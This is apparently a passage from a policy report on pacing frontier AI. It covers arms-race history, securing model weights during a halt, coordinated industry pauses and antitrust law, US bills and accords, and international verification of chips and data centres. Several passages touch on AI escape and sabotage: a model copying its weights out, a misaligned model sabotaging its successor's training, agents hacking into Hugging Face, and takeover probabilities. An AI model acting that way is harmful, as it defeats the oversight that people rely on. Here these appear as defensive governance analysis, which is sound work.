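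**Military dominance.** The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's plan to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads, by outside estimates. If an American first strike and missile defences stopped 99 per cent of them, about six would still get through, and few presidents would accept that. Armies also need years to build and deploy new weapons, and a rival may steal the designs in the meantime. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe.

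Fearon's argument is reassuring about conquest but less so about a leader's other options, such as crippling cyberattacks. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a government that expects its rival to gain the power to disarm it may attack before that happens. A visible sprint could therefore be dangerous even if it would never have produced dominance.

**Protecting the lead.** Amodei maintains that the United States can keep its lead under coordinated pacing. The government can restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and companies can stop Chinese developers from stealing weights or copying their models' outputs. For example, if China is nine months behind and keeps its present speed, a six-month halt by American companies cuts the lead to three months. If tighter controls slow China by a third during the halt, it gains only four months and the lead falls to five months.

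This reply is the most useful to a planner because companies and governments can act on it without settling the other two disputes. It has limits, since China makes its own chips and smugglers evade the controls. Security and chip controls can make a halt of some months feasible, but probably not one of several years, which would need an agreement with China.

### The Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone

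Someone who accepts the case for racing may hope to slow down once the rival is no longer close. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German programme was still at an early stage. Work at Los Alamos continued at full speed even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested a bomb that July and dropped two on Japan in August.

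Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team, joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned later that year that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

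Rotblat thought that most of his colleagues had stayed on the project because of scientific curiosity, and that many wanted to see the test before debating the bomb's use. Others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few feared for their careers. The physicist Richard Feynman later regretted that, after Germany's defeat, he never reconsidered his reason for joining.

Historians have mostly argued about why the United States used the bomb, but their explanations also help account for why work on it continued. J. Samuel Walker gives most weight to ending the war with Japan quickly, and adds the need to justify the cost, the hope of an advantage over the Soviet Union, the lack of any strong reason to hold back, and hatred of the Japanese. Barton Bernstein emphasises that President Truman inherited an assumption that the bomb would be used, and that nobody around him seriously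 questioned it. Gar Alperovitz treats the Soviet Union as the central reason, a view that many other historians think goes too far. The money mattered to officials. In March 1945, when the project's cost had reached nearly $2 billion, James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed.

The war with Japan makes this an imperfect test, because American planners had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943 and Germany was never the only reason to continue. Still, the case suggests that a large project can continue for new reasons when its first one disappears. An AI project that races because of a named rival should therefore write down what evidence would show that the rival has stopped or fallen far behind, and set dates for checking. It should also have people outside the project report the answer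 to all the staff, since in 1944 the news about Germany was secret and the one man who acted on it could not explain why.

### Contract terms and a stable older model

A military contract should set separate terms for the model in use and for future models. The developer could promise to support a named version for two years while reserving the right to suspend training or postpone later versions for safety reasons without breaching the contract. That right would partly match the government's own right to stop work. The arrangement also answers most of Thayer's objection, because the developer would have no veto over operations that use the existing model.

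The clause should state how much notice the developer gives, how long a suspension can last before the department may leave without penalty, and what help the developer provides if it does. An agreed exit helps both sides. In February, Anthropic offered to help with a transition, but nothing obliged the department to treat that offer as settling the dispute. The department may refuse such a clause, since Hegseth wanted fewer conditions from suppliers. A developer that can't get the clause should know before it signs that a halt might put it in breach.

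The supported version should be one that the department has already tested and can run on its own systems. The developer should keep a small team to fix the surrounding software, separate from the staff investigating the halted model. Support for a fixed period also addresses the court's concern about frozen systems, because most halts would end before the model became badly outdated.

A model that the developer can't switch off reassures the military, and lacking an off switch helped Anthropic in California. But the developer also can't recall such a model. If the danger that caused the halt turns out to affect the older model too, the developer can only warn the department and ask it to stop using the model. The contract should therefore require the department to consider such a warning within a fixed time and to keep a second supplier or a manual procedure ready.

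### Officials who can hear the reason

The reason for a halt may be secret. For example, a company might have found that its newest model can break into military networks, and publishing that finding could help an attacker. Officials who know only that a supplier has stopped may suspect a political protest or sabotage.

The company needs people with security clearances, and named officials they can call. Anthropic's top secret clearance as an organisation took 18 months of vetting, so the company can't arrange clearances in the week of a halt. The company and the government should each have at least two contacts available at any hour, and should practise reaching each other.

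Both of the year's disputes might have gone better with such a channel. In one, the Pentagon heard about an executive's question to a contractor and took it as a sign that Anthropic might cut off its software during an operation. In the other, in June, Anthropic had to work out from a conversation and a demonstration why the government had acted. A company should route every question about military use through its named contacts, and ask the government to do the same with its concerns.

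The first message to the government about a halt can be short, but it should explain what has stopped, whether models in military use are affected, what evidence officials can inspect, and when the company will next review the decision. Telling the government early carries a risk, because officials who learn that a model is exceptionally powerful may want it for themselves. Hiding the halt is probably worse, because customers and staff would soon notice, and officials would have reason to distrust whatever the company told them next.

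### Guarding the weights during a halt

A thief who copies a halted model gets all the progress that its developer has decided not to use. If the developer was six months ahead, the theft removes that lead at once, and the thief may continue the work without the precautions. A halt also makes theft more likely, since some staff will be leaving or angry and spies will learn from the announcement that the model is worth having.

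On the other hand, a model that serves no customers is easier to protect. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. During a halt, a developer can go further than it could with a product on sale:

- move the model to an isolated cluster where only the safety investigators can use it;
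- delete spare copies, including the partly trained versions saved during training;
- encrypt the backups and divide the key so that three of five named people must agree to open them;
- require two people to be present for any physical access;
- limit how much data can leave the cluster each day.

The last measure works because the weights are so large. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If only 5 gigabytes can leave the cluster each day, a thief would need 400 days to send out a full copy. Compression might halve that. The rule about physical access matters too, because an insider could avoid the limit by carrying out a disk. The limit also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out.

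Training methods are harder to guard than weights, but the developer can at least share the full instructions for training the halted model only with people who need them, and pay key researchers to stay until the halt ends.

As described earlier, developers still need government help to protect their weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services. A developer may therefore depend on this help while in a bitter dispute with the same government's defence ministry, so it should agree on the help before it has to refuse the government anything.

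## Arranging a joint slowdown with companies in the same country

If a leading American AI company halts alone, it loses ground first to its closest rivals, the other leading American companies. These companies also share a government that could enforce a joint promise. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so a planner needs to know which kinds of agreement are legally safe.

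### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that when one developer finds a dangerous capability in its model, the others should pause too. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
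3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only after reaching a safety threshold, which might be harder to meet than the test that the model failed.

If one model has a dangerous capability, others of similar size and design may have it too. Suppose a company discovers in March that its model can plan a biological attack, and a competitor expects to finish a similar model in May. Under a joint slowdown agreement, the competitor would stop in March, whereas it might otherwise not learn of the danger until after it had released its model.

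Developers would also restrict access to similar models they already sell and stop publishing related research. These steps could make a pause far more expensive than the earlier estimate for a halt, which assumed that sales of existing models continued.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how similar two models must be for a failure in one to pause both. Under a broad definition, one company's faulty model stops the whole industry, but under a narrow one, a rival can avoid the pause by pointing to some difference in its training methods. One solution would be to pause every model above a set score on a general capability index, then let any developer resume if its model passes the test that the first one failed.

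After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei endorsed the idea behind the third step, writing that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

### Four versions of the scheme

| Version | How it works | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers publish their test results and face public pressure to pause | Nobody can make them pause |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with penalties | A company can pay the penalty and carry on, and the contract may be illegal |
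| Mutual auditor | Each developer separately hires the same auditor, which runs the tests and calls the pauses | Developers must trust one organisation with decisions worth billions |
| Legal requirement | A regulator enforces the tests and pauses | Legislation is slow, and companies may lobby to weaken it |

Public pressure is weakest when companies would lose the most by pausing, and it discourages them from publishing bad results. Contract penalties help only if they are large. A fixed penalty of $1 billion, for example, would be less than a week of Anthropic's sales. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue.

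They see a mutual auditor as the most promising way to arrange a joint slowdown in the near term, and think the law should eventually require pauses. An auditor would apply the same tests to every company and would have less reason than a developer to want a particular result. It would also have to check that the model it tested is the one in use, for example by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from the model weights. Companies might still train their models to pass the tests, so the auditor should keep some of the tests secret.

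Developers could also use the scheme to hurt one another. A leader could report a false danger to hold back its competitors, or a laggard could trigger a pause to catch up. Whistleblowers and published methods make this riskier. A second evaluator could also repeat the decisive test during a provisional pause of a week or two, and the pause would end if the repeat test didn't confirm the result.

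### Promises to help the winner or share the prize

Companies can weaken race pressure by promising how they will behave if a rival is winning. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI described a typical trigger for this promise as a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

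A leader that trusted this promise could be more cautious. In the earlier example with one American and one Chinese competitor, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 if the American competitor stopped competing.

A rival could not enforce OpenAI's promise. It is a statement of principle that leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", and OpenAI would decide whether a rival deserved its help. The promise is also poorly suited to the present race, because several companies are about equally close and each thinks it is the careful one. OpenAI is not publicly known to have ever invoked it. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to leave the market, but signing a deal with a competitor to do so would invite an antitrust case.

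A windfall clause would reduce how much a company gains by winning the race. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that companies promise to give away part of their profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits ever reach an extraordinary share of the world economy. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, and 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of output.

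World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company earning 2 per cent of that, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $251 billion:

(1% × $1.08 trillion) + (20% × $1.2 trillion) = $10.8 billion + $240 billion

The winner would still keep almost 90 per cent of its profits, so the clause would barely reduce the commercial reward for finishing first. It would do more to reassure a competitor whose main fear is that the winner will keep everything. Making the promise early would also cost OpenAI or Anthropic little, since neither is close to the $120 billion of annual profit at which payments would begin. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned slightly more than that in 2025, but it would owe only 1 per cent of the excess.

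No frontier developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. The cap was originally 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above it would go to the non-profit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

### Why competition law may forbid a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop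 or release products.

A company might reply that the pause protects the public. Engineers tried a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Their association had banned competitive bidding because it said cheap work would endanger people, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from individual states.

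Inspections and penalties make a promise to pause credible to rivals, but they also make it legally dangerous because they are good evidence of an agreement to restrict output. Felstead therefore sees little legal risk in purely voluntary pausing and the most in a formal pausing agreement. A mutual auditor falls in between, because the companies sign nothing with each other but one company's failed test still stops another's work. Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty raises similar problems for any agreement that affects the European market.

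In September 2026, days after the leading AI companies began talking publicly about slowing down, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of an illegal agreement that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs in such a case must allege facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. Companies can therefore support the same policy in public, but private messages about who will delay what could give plaintiffs the facts they need.

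Officials have given companies little reassurance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead reports that the agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into such collaboration, and that several submissions asked them to protect safety work between AI companies. But in September Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

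### Cooperation that carries less risk

Much safety cooperation doesn't require anyone to hold back a product. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources, and argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial projects. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, however, Miller thinks companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests.

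American law offers several routes, which protect companies to different degrees:

- **Separate announcements.** Each company publishes its own conditions for pausing, without consulting the others first.
- **Joint lobbying.** Competitors may generally ask the government together for a law, even one that would restrict them all.
- **A business review letter.** Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. The letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.
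- **A registered research venture.** Under a 1984 law, companies that register joint research face the rule of reason and only single damages. The protection probably doesn't extend to an agreement to delay releases.
- **A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.** Companies that act within an agreement approved by the government have a defence against antitrust claims.

The last route comes closest to permitting a joint pause without a new law. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, proposes using section 708 of the act, or something like it, to create an industry consortium. The consortium would share security practices, report incidents, pay for independent evaluation and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays. The government must first find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must conclude that a less anticompetitive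 arrangement would not work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies.

Section 708 is permanent, unlike most of the act, but it depends on an administration that wants the agreement, and the current one has mocked the idea of a broad exemption. Companies could still draft the protocol now, with antitrust lawyers present and no discussion of prices, customers or launch dates.

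Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at a certain capability threshold, the companies would be obeying the law and could hardly be accused of conspiring. In June, however, he saw no sign that such a statute was imminent.

### From the July letter to the White House Accord

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed it, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it was that summer.

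The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, also quoted by Mowshowitz, went further. He argued that nobody should be doing capability research at a frontier developer at that point, and that the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma because each company that stopped would make it easier for the next to stop. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their companies' past promises to pause and threatening action in the Senate if they didn't keep them.

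Amodei published his three-step plan in September:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The steps need not happen in strict order. Amodei conceded that some of the coordination in the second step is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon said they supported pacing. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, reported that American antitrust specialists worried a collective slowdown would be unlawful collusion. The lawsuit followed within days.

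On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into systems;
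- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

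The accord overlaps with Amodei's first step but does almost nothing towards the second. It contains no speed limit, no trigger for slowing down and no duty to pause. The wording reported in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for boards to ensure that problems are "remediated" but doesn't say that work must stop in the meantime. A company could therefore comply fully without slowing down. The regular meetings may be more useful because they give rivals an official reason to discuss safety, though not antitrust immunity.

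### A legal wait before a new model builds the next one

In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, according to the headline of Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the end of November, he outlined a broader law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. He wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that comply would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

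Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a new model to improve other models. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. A law could require a longer wait because it would apply equally to every American developer, so none would fall behind another by waiting. In the simulation described earlier, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months.

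The value of the rule would depend on how the law defines a new model. Suppose a company improves its model every two weeks. If each update starts its own 90-day wait, the company's researchers will always be about six updates behind. If only entirely new models count, the company can avoid most of the limit by releasing its progress as updates.

The rule would also have to cover other companies' models. Otherwise, a developer could use a rival's new model in its research on the day it was released, while the rival's own researchers waited. Evaluators would also have to separate capability research from safety testing, which needs the new model immediately.

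### Who could slow a developer under the federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web described the draft's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

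| Proposal | Who could slow a developer? | On what evidence? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The Commerce regulator | A finding that a model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Once the regulator makes that finding |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The Commerce regulator | An advanced model that lacks the regulator's approval | Before release |
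| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce regulator, with government evaluators inside companies | Dangerous models, or capabilities growing too fast | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
| Anthropic's October draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Once the court agrees |

The MONITOR Act has the strongest default because a developer must obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, so uncertainty delays the release. Under Anthropic's draft, uncertainty would favour the developer, because the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Evidence about AI risk is rarely that clear. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, spanned a wide range. Safety advocates attacked the draft as weak, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws. The principles Amodei published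 in November are much stronger.

Requiring approval before release would do little about race pressure inside the companies, because a developer could keep using the unreleased model for research. Only the SAFE AI Act would explicitly let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But if its main powers took effect 18 months after it passed, that would be mid-2028 at the earliest. Amodei feared in September that a far more damaging swarm of agents was only 6 to 12 months away. A bill meant to address that danger would therefore need at least one temporary power that takes effect immediately, such as a waiting period that embedded evaluators could already check.

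### The AI Futures Project's options

Lifland and colleagues think that the US government could make American companies pace themselves today with little preparation. They propose four options, from the simplest to the hardest to run well:

1. **A temporary stop.** Companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers, so they can't train new models.
2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** For example, at least 70 per cent goes to customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable.
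3. **Older models for AI research.** Companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago.
4. **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors estimate the danger from each company, and the government requires it to stay below a maximum.

The first option is a stopgap. The government would then choose the second or third, and move to the fourth once it had competent assessors.

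Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so Lifland and colleagues would enforce the safety share in the second option by making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with it. A company that used the share for capability research would be paying for work that its competitors could use for free. However, a company may keep its most valuable methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, so the proposal starts with a share of about 5 per cent and allows auditors to approve exceptions.

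Most of the time gained from fixed shares comes early, when models are less dangerous. The nine-month rule slows progress more when models are more capable and extra time is more useful. Under this rule, the public would usually get a model before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage its successor's training.

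Limiting risk directly would reward companies for safer designs as well as for going slower. However, the example limit that Lifland and colleagues suggest is alarmingly high, at roughly 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. With three companies at that limit, the combined risk would reach 40 per cent after about 17 months. They chose this limit because they think the United States acting alone might only be able to reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. Other researchers would put both probabilities far lower.

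A limit based on judgement is also easier to abuse. Lifland and colleagues warn that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a rule about computing power treats every company alike. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical concern. A government that wants companies to cooperate might do better to start with the nine-month rule or minimum shares, and publish trial risk assessments before giving them legal force.

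### Incumbents, free riders and open-weight models

Critics suspect that a joint slowdown would protect the companies that already lead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause on training would stop smaller companies from overtaking today's leaders, who would keep selling the best products. Leaders might also write safety rules that only they could afford to follow.

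The best reply is to limit what the companies get to decide. Independent evaluators can set the triggers, officials can attend the meetings, and any antitrust exemption can cover only named safety measures and expire after a year or two. One position that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to contributors was that no exemption is needed, because existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. The slowdown rules could also leave out companies well behind the frontier, letting them catch up to a point. Requiring companies to reserve a minimum share of their computing power for customers would work against the usual aim of a cartel, which is to restrict supply and raise prices. Customers would get more of today's models but wait longer for better ones.

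Free riding is harder to prevent by private agreement. Suppose three companies agree to halt for three months and a fourth, five months behind, keeps going. When the halt ends, the fourth company is only two months behind. The three can tolerate this once, but they would lose their lead if they repeated the halt. If they tried to punish the fourth company by cutting off its chips or cloud services, they would risk a second antitrust violation, for organising a boycott.

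A law that binds every American developer would solve that problem, since the fourth company would have to stop too. Until such a law passes, companies can make short commitments that apply only if every American company within a few months of the frontier joins. Companies that are years behind don't need to take part. Neither arrangement would bind Chinese developers, but Lifland and colleagues estimate that those developers would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods.

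Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't recall them during a pause. Alaga and Schuett therefore ask participants not to publish the weights of frontier models at all, a rule that would leave the great majority of models unaffected. It wouldn't bind a foreign developer or a company outside the agreement.

Even so, open-weight models trail on cybersecurity. If the leaders find a dangerous hacking ability in their models and halt, defenders may have about half a year to repair software before anyone can download a model with the same ability. They may have somewhat longer if open-weight developers depend on copying the leaders. If the leaders instead release stronger models, they may shorten that time by giving others more to copy. A joint halt within the United States can therefore be useful, but the companies should use the time to prepare defences that will work after the capability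 becomes public.

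## Arranging a slowdown between rival states

Even a law that stopped every American developer would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Lifland and colleagues think an agreement between the two countries could gain years and potentially decades.

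An agreement between rival states to slow AI development has to work without a court or regulator that both sides obey. Each government must be able to confirm that the other has slowed and detect cheating soon enough to respond. It must also let the other side check its compliance without revealing its own secrets. These needs conflict, because an inspector who sees enough of a computer cluster to rule out a forbidden training run may also see the training methods or what the armed forces use the cluster for.

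### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain once stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without any inspections. Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had alarmed people around the world, and the three governments opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The pause began after two last Soviet tests in early November.

The halt held for a time partly because the three countries gave up little at first. They had all hurried through large series of tests beforehand, and their scientists needed time to study the results. Whichever country resumed first would also take the blame for the fallout, and it would struggle to hide tests in the atmosphere, because aircraft could collect radioactive dust far from the explosion.

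The commitment weakened well before the halt ended. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb two months later. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and did so on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever.

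Soviet engineers had prepared these tests in secret while diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but took almost eight months to start a new series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that Americans now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

The test-ban negotiators in Geneva mostly argued about underground tests. In 1958 experts from both sides had agreed on a network of roughly 170 monitoring stations. New American data then suggested that the network would often fail to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes, and a physicist calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavern might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders regarded such visits as spying. By early 1963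 the Soviet Union would accept three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. That August the two countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty did not ban underground tests.

An AI halt would resemble a ban on underground nuclear tests, since most of the work happens out of sight. An agreement would also have to define which experiments it bans. During the nuclear test moratorium, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran about 35 experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive, on the view that these were not weapons tests. AI researchers would likewise want to continue small experiments, so the agreement has to set a size limit.

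### Counting and locating the chips

Large training runs are the easiest AI activity to check, because they need thousands of specialised chips. The usual unit is Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, these are the chips needed to finish a training run in 90 days:

| Size of training run | H100 chips | Power, including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | About 130 | About 0.2 megawatts |
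| 10²⁶ operations | About 13,000 | About 18 megawatts |

The larger run uses as much electricity as 15,000 American homes, so it needs a substation and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The smaller run would fit in an ordinary office building, and the only reliable way to find it is to know where the chips went.

New chips are fairly easy to count because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. An agreement could place inspectors at the factory gates, and Chinese chip factories would have to admit them too. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. Under it, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They checked what left the factory without learning how it worked.

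Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, and even a small percentage error in the records can hide a dangerous number of them. If a country has five million H100-equivalents and the records miss 2 per cent, the 100,000 missing chips could carry out seven of the larger runs above at once. Scher and colleagues make this point against plans that track only new chips. They propose that intelligence agencies and police combine sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption data and tips from informants.

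Timing a chip's replies could also help to verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. This would detect a chip moved to another continent, but not one moved across a city. Owners of older chips could refuse to install the software this requires.

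### Declaring and inspecting data centres

Each government would then declare its large data centres, with their owners, chips and power supplies. The other side could compare the list with satellite images and its own intelligence. A false declaration would itself be evidence of deliberate concealment, because a government that had listed 40 sites couldn't easily explain leaving out another as an oversight.

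Inspectors visit the declared sites to count chips and read serial numbers. They also need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, because a state could otherwise cheat by leaving a secret cluster off its list. These visits would revive the old dispute about spying, since an undeclared building might turn out to be an intelligence agency's computing centre. Inspectors can limit what they learn by counting machines with the screens covered and the cables sealed, or by checking from outside whether the building draws enough power for a forbidden cluster. The host could refuse both, but the other side would at least know about the refusal.

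Scher and colleagues would ban any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s unless it is at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect home computers but would cover many universities and small companies.

### Checking what the chips are doing

If an agreement lets data centres keep serving customers, inspectors must be able to tell that work apart from training. In conventional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data to keep their copies of the model in step. Serving a customer takes a much smaller group of chips. Inspectors could install devices that measure or restrict the traffic between groups, so that a cluster can still serve customers but can't efficiently train a large model. Lifland and colleagues call this an "inference-only" retrofit, where inference means running a finished model.

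This test is becoming less reliable. In reinforcement learning, a model mostly generates attempts at a task, which looks much like serving customers, and its weights change only occasionally. Inspectors would need to see those changes as well.

Inspectors can also check an owner's records by repeating parts of the work. During a permitted run, the owner regularly saves the weights and gives inspectors a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, which reveals nothing about the weights. Inspectors later pick a few stretches of the run at random and have a trusted cluster repeat them. If the new fingerprint doesn't match, the owner did something other than what it reported. Inspectors need to check only a small sample. If an owner falsifies 200 records and inspectors repeat a random 1 per cent of the work, they have an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. However, the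 check covers only chips that inspectors know about, and chips must give nearly identical results each time, which takes careful engineering.

The repeat run would expose the owner's code unless it took place somewhere neither side could spy on. The two countries could jointly build a small sealed cluster inside the owner's country. It would send out only "match" or "no match". Each side would fear that the other had tampered with the equipment. They could reduce this fear by buying twice as many parts as they need and letting each side pick some at random to take apart.

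Lifland and colleagues think software checks should be hard for a company to defeat without physically tampering with its own data centre. A state could do this, or alter the chips before delivery, so agreements between states need hardware that is harder to tamper with.

### People who would know

A secret project needs staff, some of whom may object to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most dangerous research. Inspectors could interview them regularly and notice when several well-known researchers stop publishing and move to the same town.

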